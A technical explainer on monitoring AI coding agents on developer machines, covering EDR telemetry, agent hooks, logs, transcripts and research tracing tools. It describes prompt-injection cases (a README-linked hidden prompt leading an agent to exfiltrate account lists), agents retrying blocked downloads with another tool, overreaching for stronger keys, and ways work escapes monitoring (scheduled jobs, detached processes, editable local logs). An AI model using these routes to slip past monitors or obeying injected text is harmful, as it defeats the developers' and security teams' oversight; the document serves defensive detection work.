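# Monitoring what AI agents do on developer machines and build runners

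## How an AI agent's work appears to the operating system

A coding agent is a program in which a language model completes a software task by choosing and running commands, editing files and calling tools. Examples include Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent searches the project, edits files and reruns the tests until they pass. It does this on an endpoint, which here means a developer's workstation or a CI runner, the often temporary machine that runs automated builds and tests.

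Companies already monitor these machines for intruders. Security engineers wrote most of the monitoring rules when only people and fairly predictable programs used a developer's machine. Coding agents start shells, download files and read configuration all day, and many of the rules treat those actions as signs of a break-in.

### The agent loop

The language model usually runs on its provider's servers and produces only text. The agent is the local program that turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent:

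1. The agent sends a prompt to the model's API, the web address at which the provider accepts requests. The prompt holds the user's request, background instructions and a list of tools the model may ask for. One of these is a shell tool, with fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, for instance a call to run `cat README.md`.
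3. The agent carries out the call. For a command, it starts a shell, which runs the command and exits.
4. The agent appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the API.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a message with no tool call. The developer may see only that last message.

For *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) of the security company Sysdig captured the system calls, or requests to the operating system's kernel, made by Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. In one session, the agent repeated its loop five times in ten seconds. Each time, it started a new bash shell, ran one command and let the shell exit, and it called the model's API between commands. The developer saw a single response, but the system calls included 64 program starts and several outbound HTTPS connections.

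Five shells and 64 program starts make about thirteen starts per command, presumably because one command to a build tool or a test runner sets off many others. The record of which process started which, from parent to child, is the process tree. The tree below is an illustration of such a session, much trimmed, and not a copy of Sysdig's capture:

```
terminal
└─ bash                    the developer's own shell
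   └─ coding agent         connects to the model's API after each command
      ├─ bash              1: look at the project
      │  └─ ls
      ├─ bash              2: find the relevant code
      │  └─ grep
      ├─ bash              3: run the tests
      │  └─ npm
      │     └─ sh
      │        └─ node
      ├─ bash              4: check what changed
      │  └─ git
      └─ bash              5: run a short script
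         └─ python3
            └─ sh
```

Sysdig sells detection for this layer, and one session is not enough to calculate an average. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from the daily work of 43 developers, mostly on research software. A request led on average to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The median request needed only two tool calls, while one in ten needed 30 or more. Sysdig's five commands were therefore an ordinary amount of work.

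### What security software records

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records process, file and network events on an endpoint, raises alerts and can block actions. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), the White House memorandum that set out how US agencies should adopt EDR, described it as combining continuous monitoring and data collection with rule-based automated response and analysis. The rules run on the stream of recorded events, called telemetry.

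A process start produces the most detailed record. Microsoft's *DeviceProcessEvents*, the reference page for one table in the company's Defender product, lists the fields: the time, the program's name and file hash, the full command line, the user account, the same details for the process that started it, and the name of that process's parent. Each record therefore covers a process, its parent and its grandparent. In the tree above, the record for `node` under the test run would include `node`, `sh` and `npm`, but not the coding agent. An analyst has to link several records by process number and start time to trace the process back to the agent.

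Coverage of other events varies by product. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026) lists the events a product must record to be certified by NIAP, a US government body. These include logins, process creation, the code libraries that processes load and the names of files they create. File reads and network connections are optional, so a buyer who wants to know when a program opens a key file has to check that the product records it.

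*Commanding attention* compares the system records left when Claude Code created a file on Linux in three different ways. Griggs, of the security company Red Canary, ran the tests in the autumn of 2025. In the first, the agent used its built-in editing tool, and its own Node.js process appeared in the record as the file's creator. In the second, the agent used a small local tool server, which it reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Python created the file, two steps below the agent in the process tree. In the third, the tool server ran on another computer. The file appeared there, and the developer's machine recorded only an outbound connection, with an address and a port number.

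The agent did not start a shell in any of these records. The loop with short-lived shells is common, but a rule triggered by the start of a shell would have missed all three tests. Griggs also notes that the same prompt can lead to very different chains of execution on two machines, depending on which tools each has installed.

### Why the agent has the developer's access

Operating systems mostly grant rights to accounts, and a new process normally runs under the account of the process that started it. An agent launched from the developer's terminal therefore has the developer's file permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the agent can run any command the user could run. The shells the agent starts also run under the developer's account, and they usually inherit the agent's environment variables, where developers often keep access tokens.

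Encryption tied to a user's account gives no extra protection against an agent running under that account. Browsers on Windows encrypt saved credentials with the Data Protection API, which decrypts them for programs running under the same user. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* documents a case in which Claude Code used a popular add-on for browser automation. The process chain ran from bash through `browse.exe` and `node.exe` to PowerShell, which used the API to decrypt browser credentials. Sophos judged the activity almost certainly benign, but its product blocked it.

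Agents can limit their own actions by asking the user first or by running commands in a sandbox, an operating-system boundary that restricts the files, network and processes a program can reach. These limits have gaps. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where, according to Anthropic, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. So when an analyst asks a developer about a command that ran an hour ago, the developer may well not have seen it.

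### Four signals of intrusion

Four kinds of event matter most on a developer's machine. Each was a good sign of an intruder before agents arrived, but agents now produce all four during normal work.

Shell spawning is when a program that is not a shell starts one. A word processor or a web server has little reason to do so, and when one suddenly runs bash, the most likely cause is that somebody has exploited a flaw in it. This inference assumes, as Hernández and Lo Prete spell out, that a program's code limits what it does, so an observer can learn its normal behaviour and flag departures. But an agent's code permits nearly anything, and what the agent does on a given day depends on its prompt.

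An interpreter is a program that runs code given to it as text, such as bash, PowerShell, Python or Node.js. Interpreters are chained when one starts another, for example when a shell starts Python, which starts a second shell. Attackers chain interpreters to pass code along as text, disguise it at each step and leave little on the disk for a scanner to examine. Agents chain them because a short throwaway script is often the easiest way to get a job done. Agents' scripts can also resemble disguised ones. Sophos has a rule, more than five years old, for malicious PowerShell that uses a certain string-formatting trick to obscure its commands. It has had to tighten the rule because agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting.

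Outbound HTTP is a request from the machine to a web address. An intruder needs a channel like this to fetch tools, receive commands and carry data away. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names remote control of the machine as the most direct threat from open network access, followed by data theft. Browsers make web requests constantly, so the useful sign was a request from a program with no obvious reason to make one. Dual-use system tools are the classic example. These are legitimate programs, often shipped with the operating system, that attackers also use to download, run or hide things. Sophos watched Codex try to fetch a Python installer from python.org with `certutil`, a Windows certificate utility. Sophos's product blocked several attempts over ten minutes. The agent then switched to `bitsadmin`, another Windows utility,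 and the product blocked that too. The download was legitimate. Trying another tool after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but Sophos now finds harmless agents doing it routinely.

Access to secret files is another signal. A secret is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. Developers' machines hold many, including login keys in `~/.ssh`, service tokens in a project's `.env` file and saved sessions in the browser. Few programs have a reason to open these files. The SSH client reads SSH keys and the browser reads its own store, so any other program that read them stood out. This signal accounts for much of the conflict between agents and existing rules. In one week of June 2026, credential-access rules made up 56.2% of the blocking hits that Sophos traced to agents, counted by the number of machines affected. Rules about suspicious execution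 came next with 28.8%. These figures come from Sophos' own Windows customers and show how the hits were divided among the rules, not how many agents triggered a rule.

### Four possible sources of one event

Suppose an alert shows that a Python script, running under a developer's account, read a cloud access key and then connected to an outside address. The developer may have run the script by hand, or malware may have run it. An agent may also have run it, either because its task called for it, such as deploying a test version of a website, or without anyone wanting it to.

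An agent can go wrong by overreaching or by being misdirected. Overreach involves no attacker. For example, an agent told to fix a deployment might fail and then look for a more powerful key that will make the deployment succeed. In misdirection, someone else steers the agent.

The main way to misdirect an agent is prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a file as text through the same channel, and can't reliably tell instructions from data. NVIDIA lists malicious repositories, pull requests, project instruction files and responses from MCP servers among the sources of such instructions. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack by telling an agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to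 a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read the system's list of user accounts and sent the list to an outside server, in a command disguised as a build step.

Malware can also use the agent itself. Griggs reports that in the 2025 s1ngularity attack, which spread through compromised JavaScript packages, the attackers prompted AI command-line tools to search the machine for cryptocurrency wallets and key files. A genuine agent that the developer had installed therefore carried out the search.

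A case from the security company Elastic shows that system events alone may reveal little about the intent behind an agent's actions. On a Mac where a developer already used Claude Code, an agent session ran tools with fewer approval prompts, contacted an address published through a tunnel, made a local service reachable from outside and set up a way to keep that connection alive. All of this appeared as ordinary process, file and network events under a trusted, signed program. A developer who wants to show a colleague an unfinished web page could ask for all of these steps, as could an intruder who wants a way back in.

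The right response depends on which of the four sources is responsible. The developer's own command may need no response, and an agent's legitimate task may call for a change to the rule. If an agent was misdirected, someone has to stop it and find the text that misdirected it. Malware may require disconnecting the machine from the network. Telling the agent's process from the developer's is mostly a matter of checking program paths and process ancestry, but these don't show whether the agent was doing what it should.

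### Actions and intent

Operating system monitoring can show that a process started, its command line, the account it ran under and, where the product collects such events, which files it opened and which addresses it contacted. It cannot show why the process did these things. Zheng and colleagues call this the semantic gap. For example, a system monitor can record an agent writing a script but cannot tell whether the script is a data analysis or a malicious payload. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of writing to `/etc/crontab`, the Linux file that lists scheduled jobs, which is harmless or malicious only in relation to the request that led to it.

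Hernández and Lo Prete accept the limit and build their detections on actions alone. They reason that a manipulated agent must still open the credential file or make the connection, whatever text manipulated it. This reasoning holds for actions that are dangerous no matter who takes them, but it helps much less with the cloud key above, which an agent might read either to do its task or to steal the key.

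Scheduled jobs can also break the link between recorded actions and the agent. Bao and colleagues had an agent install a job that opened a remote shell an hour later. The shell's parent process was the system's scheduler, which the agent had not started, so the process tree did not connect the shell to the agent. Their tool labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens or runs the file. This let them trace the shell back to the original exchange with the model. They tested the tool on two staged attacks and have not yet measured how often the labeling goes wrong.

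Both research tools also capture the text that passes between agent and model, so an analyst can compare the request with the action. This helps considerably when the request is "summarise this file" and the action is an upload to an unknown server. But if the request is "get the deployment working", an analyst may still be unable to tell, even with the full text, whether reading the production key was part of the job.

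## Collecting the events and telling the agent from the developer

An analyst has to combine records from several places to find out whether a developer, an agent or malware caused an event. The operating system reports processes, files and connections. Many agents also offer hooks (points in their loop where they call an outside program), and some export their own logs. The company that runs the model may keep a copy of the conversation.

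| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system events | Program starts at any depth below the agent, plus file and network events where the product collects them | The user's request, the model's replies and the session an action belonged to |
| Agent hooks | Each tool call as the agent made it, with the command, file path or MCP server | What the command went on to do, and any agent without a working hook |
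| The agent's own logs | Tool calls, approvals, model requests, user and session | What the command went on to do, and often the command itself until an administrator turns that detail on |
| The provider's transcripts | Prompts, replies, tool calls and their results | Anything the agent did not send to the model, and the machine it ran on |

### Operating-system events

On Windows, these events come from an EDR product or from Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that writes process starts, network connections and new files to the event log. Sysmon does not log ordinary file reads. On a Mac, Apple's Endpoint Security framework passes process and file events, including file opens, to approved security software. That software needs a separate framework to monitor network traffic.

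Linux has two main ways to collect these events. The older is the kernel's audit system, which delivers events to a program called auditd. The newer is eBPF, which runs small verified programs inside the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that traced much of the overhead of auditing to switching between programs and copying events out of the kernel. An eBPF program can discard most events before they are copied. AgentSight, the research monitor from the previous section, tracks process creation inside the kernel and passes on only events from the agent and its descendant processes.

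The main advantage of these sensors is that they run outside the agent. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that an agent's built-in controls run in the agent's own process, with its privileges, so a manipulated agent may switch them off. An agent needs administrator rights to switch off a kernel sensor.

### Elastic's hook pipeline

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company's security staff used hooks in Cursor to record what agents did on its developers' machines. At each hook, Cursor starts a program and passes it a JSON description of the event. At some hooks, Cursor also waits for the program to reply `allow`, `deny` or `ask`, where `ask` makes Cursor ask the user whether to allow the action.

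| Event | Does Cursor wait for a reply? |
|---|---|
| Session starts or ends | No |
| Before a shell command | Yes |
| After a shell command | No |
| Before a call to an MCP tool | Yes |
| After a call to an MCP tool | No |
| Before the agent reads a file | Yes |
| After the agent edits a file | No |
| After any tool call succeeds or fails | No |
| A sub-agent (a helper the agent starts) begins | Yes |
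| A sub-agent finishes, or the agent's loop ends | No |

Elastic wanted only a record, but it also had to register the events where Cursor waits for a reply. The event before a shell command contains the command text, and the event before a file read is the only read event that Cursor offers. Elastic's script, about 280 lines of bash, replies `allow` before it accesses the disk, so if the logging fails, Elastic loses a log entry and the developer notices nothing. A hook that is meant to refuse commands can't reply first, because it has to examine the command.

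A hook program can also crash before it responds. By default, Cursor then lets the action go ahead, which is called failing open. An administrator can set `failClosed` on a hook so that a crash blocks the action instead. Failing open suits a hook that only records events, because a bug in the script shouldn't stop anyone's work, but the only sign of the bug may be missing events.

When Elastic rolled out its Cursor hooks, the deployment tool reported success on every machine, but no events came in. Cursor reads its hook configuration only when it starts, and developers already had it open. The tool now detects a running copy of Cursor and prompts the user to restart it. The team also lost time because Cursor splits the hook's command at spaces, so a script in a folder with a space in its name never runs, and Cursor gives no error.

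Elastic's Linux workstations had no device management, so the company sent them the hook through Cursor's administration console. The console can distribute a command but not a file, so Elastic put the compressed script inside the command, which installs it on first use after checking its hash. This method reaches only people signed in to the company's Cursor account, so it collects nothing from developers using a personal login.

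Elastic also had to revise its log format. The first version stored the user's identity and the raw event from Cursor, but the command's position varied by event type, which made searches hard to write. The script now copies the tool name, command, file path and MCP server to fixed fields and keeps the raw event with them. Cursor changes its events often, and the raw copy preserves new fields that the script does not yet extract.

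### How many events to expect

In the first two months after the rollout in May 2026, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. Taking two months as 61 days:

13,000,000 ÷ 1,100 machines ÷ 61 days ≈ 194 events per machine per day

The figure is about 275 if we count only working days, about 43 in two months. These averages include idle machines and machines that joined late, so a busy machine will send far more.

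A single action can also produce more than one event. Going by Elastic's list, a successful shell command should produce three events (before, after and the general success event) and a file read two, so the 194 events are perhaps 65 to 100 actions. Zhu and colleagues measured 10.8 tool calls per request. At that rate, the developer would make six to nine requests a day, which seems plausible for someone who uses an agent regularly but not constantly.

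Process monitoring produces more events than hooks do. The five commands in Sysdig's ten-second session would have produced about 15 hook events, compared with 64 program starts. At a company of Elastic's size, hooks produce an average of only about 213,000 events a day, so storage is unlikely to be the reason not to collect them.

File reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one on Elastic's machines, so a monitor that records only commands would miss most of what the agents did. Nearly a fifth of the events came from Cursor's command-line version, which fires the same hooks as the editor. The script tells the two apart by checking environment variables that only the editor sets.

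Hooks record only the agent's requests to its tools. If the agent runs `npm test`, Elastic's log contains only that command. If a test script then opens a key file, Cursor's file-read hook presumably does not fire, because the agent did not read the file itself. When the agent prints a file with a shell command, the path appears in the command field, so a search of the file-path field will miss it.

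The log also sits in a file on the developer's machine until Elastic's software ships it. Until then, the developer or an agent running under the same account could alter it. Elastic accepts this and watches for machines that stay active but stop sending events, since tampering would leave such a gap.

### The agent's own logs

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for exporting logs, measurements and traces from programs to a collector. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference page for Claude Code's export, lists events for prompts, model requests, tool calls, permission decisions and changes of permission mode, among others. The export is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, it still omits command text and file paths, and a call to a user-configured MCP server appears only as `mcp_tool`. The export includes these details only if the setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` is also on, so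 a security team needs both to see which commands an agent ran.

Neither the operating system nor Elastic's hook log records permission decisions. The agent's own log gives the decision for each tool call and its source, such as a user's click, a hook or the configuration, which helps show whether the developer approved the command in an alert. The source `config` is ambiguous, however. If the user picks "don't ask again" in the interactive program, the log attributes only that first choice to the user and marks later calls as `config`. It also uses `config` for decisions made by company policy or the current permission mode.

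Claude Code has no account of its own, so its logs record every action under the developer's identity. But when it connects with an API key or through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the logs contain only installation and session identifiers, with no email address. In those cases, Anthropic advises administrators to add the developer's identity themselves.

Administrators can set the collector's address through managed settings, which the IT department deploys and which override the developer's own. Before version 2.1.217, developers could still redirect one type of data to another collector through their own settings. In current versions, they can turn off the export of a type of data unless the managed settings also specify the exporter.

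Matching these logs to hook records is simple because Claude Code gives each tool call a `tool_use_id` and passes the same ID to its hooks. Matching the logs to process events is harder. Niemi joins the two by machine and time in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*. The agent's log supplies the request, and the EDR record supplies the child processes, files and connections. Sub-agents can run commands at the same moment, so comparing the command text as well reduces the risk of a wrong match. Anthropic's list of attributes for the exporting machine includes the operating system and processor type but no machine name, so a team may have to add one before this join works.

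Niemi also rebuilds whole sessions by sorting their events by `event.sequence`, a counter that Anthropic defines per process. If a developer closes a session and resumes it in a new process, the numbers may repeat, so it is safer to sort by time first and use the counter to break ties.

A newer option may allow an exact join. When tracing is turned on, a feature still in beta, Claude Code puts a trace identifier in an environment variable in each shell it starts. Programs that read this variable can attach their own records to the same trace. A sensor that recorded environment variables could in principle use the identifier to match any process to the tool call that caused it.

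### The provider's transcripts

The fourth source needs nothing on the developer's machine. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that companies on its Enterprise plan could retrieve Claude Code sessions through the Compliance API, which they already used to get records of staff chats. The feature began in beta.

Anthropic records each conversation as its requests reach the company's servers. A transcript therefore shows what the model received and returned, "not what occurred on the device", according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. If the model asks to run `npm test`, the transcript contains the command and the output the agent sent back, but not the programs the test started. It also does not name the machine or the working directory. By default the API shortens each tool input and each text result to 10,000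 bytes.

The API also doesn't return sessions that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console, sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or sessions covered by an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data. A missing transcript is therefore weak evidence that no agent ran. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), an article that presents the view of the vendor Token Security, adds that the transcripts omit the hooks and configuration files on the machine and any work done with another company's model.

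The transcripts provide a copy that neither the developer nor a misdirected agent can edit from the machine. New messages typically appear within minutes, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop a command. Anthropic keeps the transcripts for six years by default.

Claude Code also stores unencrypted transcripts on the developer's machine, in `~/.claude/projects/`. According to Anthropic, it keeps them for 30 days by default. Investigators can use them if they collect them before they are deleted, but any process running under the developer's account can read them and could change them.

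### Recognising the agent's processes

Most alerts will still begin with a process event, and the analyst then has to decide whether an agent caused it. Hernández and Lo Prete found that three common agents look quite different at the operating-system level.

| Agent | Main process | What a rule can match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A bundled program built on Bun, which runs JavaScript | The path where the installer put it |
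| Gemini CLI | A script running in the system's shared Node.js | The script's path, since the program is just Node.js |
| Codex CLI | A standalone program written in Rust | The program's own path |

A rule that labelled every Node.js process as Gemini CLI would also label the developer's web server. Such rules can also go out of date quickly. Claude Code appeared as a Node.js process in Griggs' tests in autumn 2025, but by March 2026 Sysdig was describing it as a Bun program. Whether the difference came from a new version or another installation method, a rule written for the Node.js process would have missed the Bun program. Someone has to recheck the rules when an agent updates.

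Once a sensor has found the agent's main process, it can label all of that process's descendants. This usually separates the agent from the developer, even though both use the same account. A command the developer types in a terminal descends from the terminal's shell, and if the agent runs the same command, the agent's process is between the shell and the command in the ancestry. Elastic's claim that EDR cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the developer's is therefore too strong for command-line agents, provided the EDR product keeps the full ancestry.

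Agents inside an editor are harder to distinguish from the developer. Cursor is derived from Microsoft's VS Code, where the built-in terminal is a descendant of the editor's process, so a shell the developer opens there and a shell the agent starts can share most of their ancestor processes. A matching hook record shows that the agent ran the command, because the hook fires only for the agent's commands.

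Process ancestry no longer links work to the agent when that work continues outside the agent's process tree. For example, the scheduled job in Bao and colleagues' test ran under the system's scheduler. A process can also detach from its parent and keep running after the parent exits, in which case the operating system assigns it a new parent. A sensor that labelled the process when it started can keep the label, but an analyst who reconstructs the tree afterwards may find the process cut off from the agent. Work can also pass through a file that an unrelated program uses later.

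### Finding machines that send nothing

All the collection methods above can fail without an error, so a security team needs an independent list of the machines that have an agent. Elastic suggests osquery, which presents a machine's state as searchable tables. Sysdig has a rule that fires when a package manager or installer starts a process matching an agent's installation. The settings directories that the three agents create (`~/.claude/`, `~/.gemini/` and `~/.codex/`) are further clues, although they can remain after the developer removes the agent.

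The team then compares this list with the machines that sent hook events. If a machine has an agent but sent no events, the agent may be unused, Cursor may need a restart, the developer may be using a personal login, or the hook may be disabled. If process records show the agent running on a day without hook events, the collection is broken or someone has turned it off. If they show no agent process, the agent probably wasn't used that day.

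Companies seem to overestimate how much they know about their AI agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, cited by The Hacker News, 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high, yet 82% had discovered an agent in the past year that security, IT or governance staff had not known about. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for this problem, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

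The inventory should also cover MCP servers, because each one can send text to the agent. Elastic had relied on people remembering to mention the servers they used. Its hook log showed more than 300 servers, and 86% of them had only one or two users.

### Joining the model's reply to the system call

All the joins so far rely on the agent to report its own tool calls. AgentSight takes the conversation from outside. Zheng and colleagues attach eBPF programs to the functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL that send and receive data, where the text is still readable. Other eBPF programs record the agent's process starts, file opens and network connections. AgentSight then links a model reply to a system event by three signals:

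- **Lineage:** the process that acted descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the action came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model replies with a request to download a file from a certain address, and a fifth of a second later a descendant of the agent starts `curl` with that address. The time, ancestry and argument signals all link the process to the request. If the agent first asks the user for permission and the user takes ten seconds to answer, the time signal fails, and only ancestry and arguments link the two. The argument signal can also fail, for instance when the model asks to run a script that builds the address itself.

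After this linking, AgentSight passes the combined record to a second language model to check for actions that don't fit the request. In the prompt-injection test from the previous section, the linking stage reduced 521 events to 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score and labeled the actions inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. This is one successful case, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the model flags ordinary sessions. A security team would need that rate before sending the scores to its analysts.

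They measured the cost on three tasks with Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The mean is 2.9%, so the paper's claim of "less than 3%" holds for the average but not for two of the three tasks. Model replies vary in length from run to run, so with only three runs, the one-second difference on the coding task could be partly chance. The figures still suggest that a developer would hardly notice the sensor. They do not include the price or delay of the second model, which works separately from the agent.

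Reading the conversation this way depends on which encryption library the agent uses. An agent built on a different library needs its own attachment point, so AgentSight may need maintenance when a vendor rebuilds its agent. The captured text can include source code and secrets, whereas Elastic chose not to log prompts, replies or file contents.

### Following work through a file

Agent-Warden leaves the conversation aside and concentrates on the broken process tree. Cui and colleagues give every process and file a mark that is either 0 or 1, and they set the agent's mark to 1 at the start. Each event they track then has a direction, from a source *u* to a target *v*, and updates the target:

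mark(*v*) ← mark(*v*) OR mark(*u*)

A mark of 1 therefore spreads and never returns to 0. Four rules determine the direction:

1. **Starting a process:** the child takes its parent's mark. A process that loads a new program keeps its mark.
2. **Writing:** a file takes the mark of a process that writes to it. Renaming the file does not remove the mark, which belongs to the kernel's record of the file and not to its name.
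3. **Reading:** a process takes the mark of a file it reads.
4. **Exiting:** when a marked child ends, its parent takes the mark.

The following example is close to the one in their test. The monitoring script was already on the machine and is unrelated to the agent.

| Step | Event | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts a task script | The task script (rule 1) |
| 2 | The task script writes a temporary file | The file (rule 2) |
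| 3 | The task script starts `mv`, which renames the file | `mv` (rule 1); the file stays marked |
| 4 | The monitoring script starts `cat` | Nothing |
| 5 | `cat` reads the renamed file | `cat` (rule 3) |
| 6 | `cat` exits | The monitoring script (rule 4) |
| 7 | The monitoring script writes to its log | The log (rule 2) |

A process tree would connect the agent to only the first three steps. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions, on both processors that Cui and colleagues tried. But they wrote the task to produce exactly this chain, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but doesn't show how useful the marks are on a busy machine.

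The rules also create false links. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a parent may take its child's mark at step 6 without ever using the child's output. The problem is worse on developer machines, because agents and developers work on the same files. If the agent edits a source file and the developer opens it in an editor, rule 3 marks the editor, and rule 1 then marks every terminal and command the editor starts. Read literally, rule 4 would also mark the developer's shell when the agent exits. Within hours, most of the developer's activity could carry the agent's mark.

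A team that adopts this approach should therefore record why each process was marked. Descent from the agent is good evidence that the agent ran a command. A mark from a file read shows only that the agent's work may have influenced the process. Such a mark is more useful for tracing back from a known incident than for raising an alert. Agent-Warden provides the information needed to distinguish them by sending out each link as a separate record.

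The prototype's marking misses some actions because it does not follow files that programs map directly into memory, or io_uring, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing. It also loses the marks on files when the machine restarts, and can lose them when memory runs short.

To measure Agent-Warden's overhead, Cui and colleagues repeated a cycle of process starts, file reads and writes, and renames 1,000 times. Agent-Warden added 0.2% or 1.1% to the running time on a fast desktop processor, depending on the version, and 3.5% on a slower ARM one. On the desktop, the variation between runs was larger than the added time. These figures and AgentSight's come from different tasks and different kinds of recording, so we can't tell from them which tool slows the machine less. Both papers report overhead in the low single digits, in percent, but neither tested a full working day.

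### How much ordinary EDR misses

Vendors of newer tools make a stronger claim than the evidence above supports. In *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* (Alspach, 2026), Corde argues that because agents sit inside their own platforms, "you can't actually see them with traditional EDRs". Corde is the product chief of SentinelOne, which had just announced a product for monitoring agents.

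Ordinary EDR records what agents do on the machine, as Sophos' blocks of Codex and Claude Code showed. Hernández and Lo Prete report that many existing detections, such as those for remote shells and data theft, apply to agents without change. The difficulty in these cases was too many alerts about real actions.

Corde is right that process records leave out the session. His product connects the first prompt to the actions that follow. Niemi does the same with two sets of logs, and AgentSight does it with eBPF.

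His claim is also stronger for agents that work inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software on the host normally records the virtual machine as one process and can't follow the programs inside it. Claude's model runs on Anthropic's servers, although Corde describes Claude on a user's device in the interview as a virtual machine with the model embedded in it. The commands Claude Code ran in a terminal appeared as ordinary processes in both Sophos' and Sysdig's records. A buyer should ask where the agent's commands run before deciding that the existing EDR is enough.

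### A minimum set of fields

The fields below are enough to connect an alert to a process, the process to an agent, and the agent's action to a session. They are meant for setups that have an EDR product or kernel sensor, plus either hooks or the agent's exported logs.

| Fields | Usual source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time, machine name and user account | Every source | Joining records |
| Process number and start time, program path and hash, full command line | Operating system | Identifying the process |
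| The same details for the parent, with a chain back to the agent | Operating system | Telling the agent from the developer |
| Path of each sensitive file opened, and the process that opened it | Operating system, if the product collects it | Catching reads by scripts that the agent starts |
| Destination address, port and, where possible, domain name | Operating system | Tracing downloads and uploads |
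| Agent name and version, and whether it ran in an editor, a terminal or remotely | Hook or agent log | Choosing the right fingerprint |
| Session identifier and tool-call identifier | Hook or agent log | Reconstructing the session |
| Tool name, with the command, file path or MCP server | Hook or agent log | Comparing the request with the result |
| Permission mode, decision and source of the decision | Agent log | Finding out whether a person approved the action |
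| Success or failure, and duration | Hook or agent log | Spotting repeated attempts |
| Basis of any link to an agent: ancestry, matching command and time, or a file | The team's own analysis | Separating strong links from weak ones |

Elastic's published log entry has no process number, and adding one would make the joins much more reliable. The agent starts the hook script, so the script could record its parent's process number. In most cases, that number would identify the agent in the EDR record, or a shell just below it in the process tree. Elastic's example also gives the time only to the second. That's adequate for one agent running a command every two seconds, but several sub-agents can start dozens of programs within the same second, and recording milliseconds would take almost no extra storage.

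## Detecting suspicious shells and chained interpreters

A rule that alerts whenever a coding agent starts a shell would fire constantly. Elastic's machines each averaged perhaps 65 to 100 agent actions a day, with about four file reads for each shell command, so agents ran at most 13 to 20 shell commands a day per machine. On 1,100 machines, that could mean 14,000 to 22,000 alerts a day, most of them presumably for builds, searches and tests.

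The event is still worth recording because it helps an analyst reconstruct what the agent did and when. Elastic records it with a "building block" rule for AI tools that start other programs, and uses the results to support other rules and investigations. On the Mac with the tunnel described earlier, this rule recorded commands as routine as `git status`. Its volume jumped the day before the suspicious session, but Elastic used the jump only as information about timing and process ancestry.

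Elastic is stricter with OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that can install add-ons called skills from a public registry. Attackers have published skills that download and run code to steal cryptocurrency wallets. Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* rule raises a medium-severity alert when the assistant starts a shell, an interpreter or one of several dual-use system tools. Elastic tags the rule as noisy. The rule suits a company that hasn't approved OpenClaw, where any sign of the program matters, but a company that has approved it would soon get the same flood of alerts.

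Alerting on shell starts can be useful where the agent's job is narrow. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a detector for agents hosted on Google's servers, which fires when a program that doesn't normally start shells does so. An operator can know what a hosted customer-service agent normally runs, but there is no comparable list of normal programs for a developer's coding agent.

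### What Sophos found in one week

In the June 2026 study described in the first section, Sophos selected rule hits from processes descended from AI agents. It counted each machine once per rule, no matter how many times the rule fired there.

Some of the rules block an action, while others only record it silently. Sophos sorted both kinds by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It added a category called "Disrupt" for cases where a further layer of protection had intervened.

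| Category | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (stealing passwords and keys) | 56.2% | under 10% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Disrupt | 4.1% | under 10% |
| Evasion (avoiding security controls) | under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control (communicating with an attacker's server) | under 4.1% | 34.0% |

The silent hits come from the agent loop. Sophos attributes the large shares for evasion and for command and control to network calls, child processes and command lines that resemble an attacker's. The blocking hits come from narrower rules, mostly about credentials. In the "Disrupt" cases Sophos examined, agents had tried to run programs that few other computers had run, and none of the programs appeared malicious.

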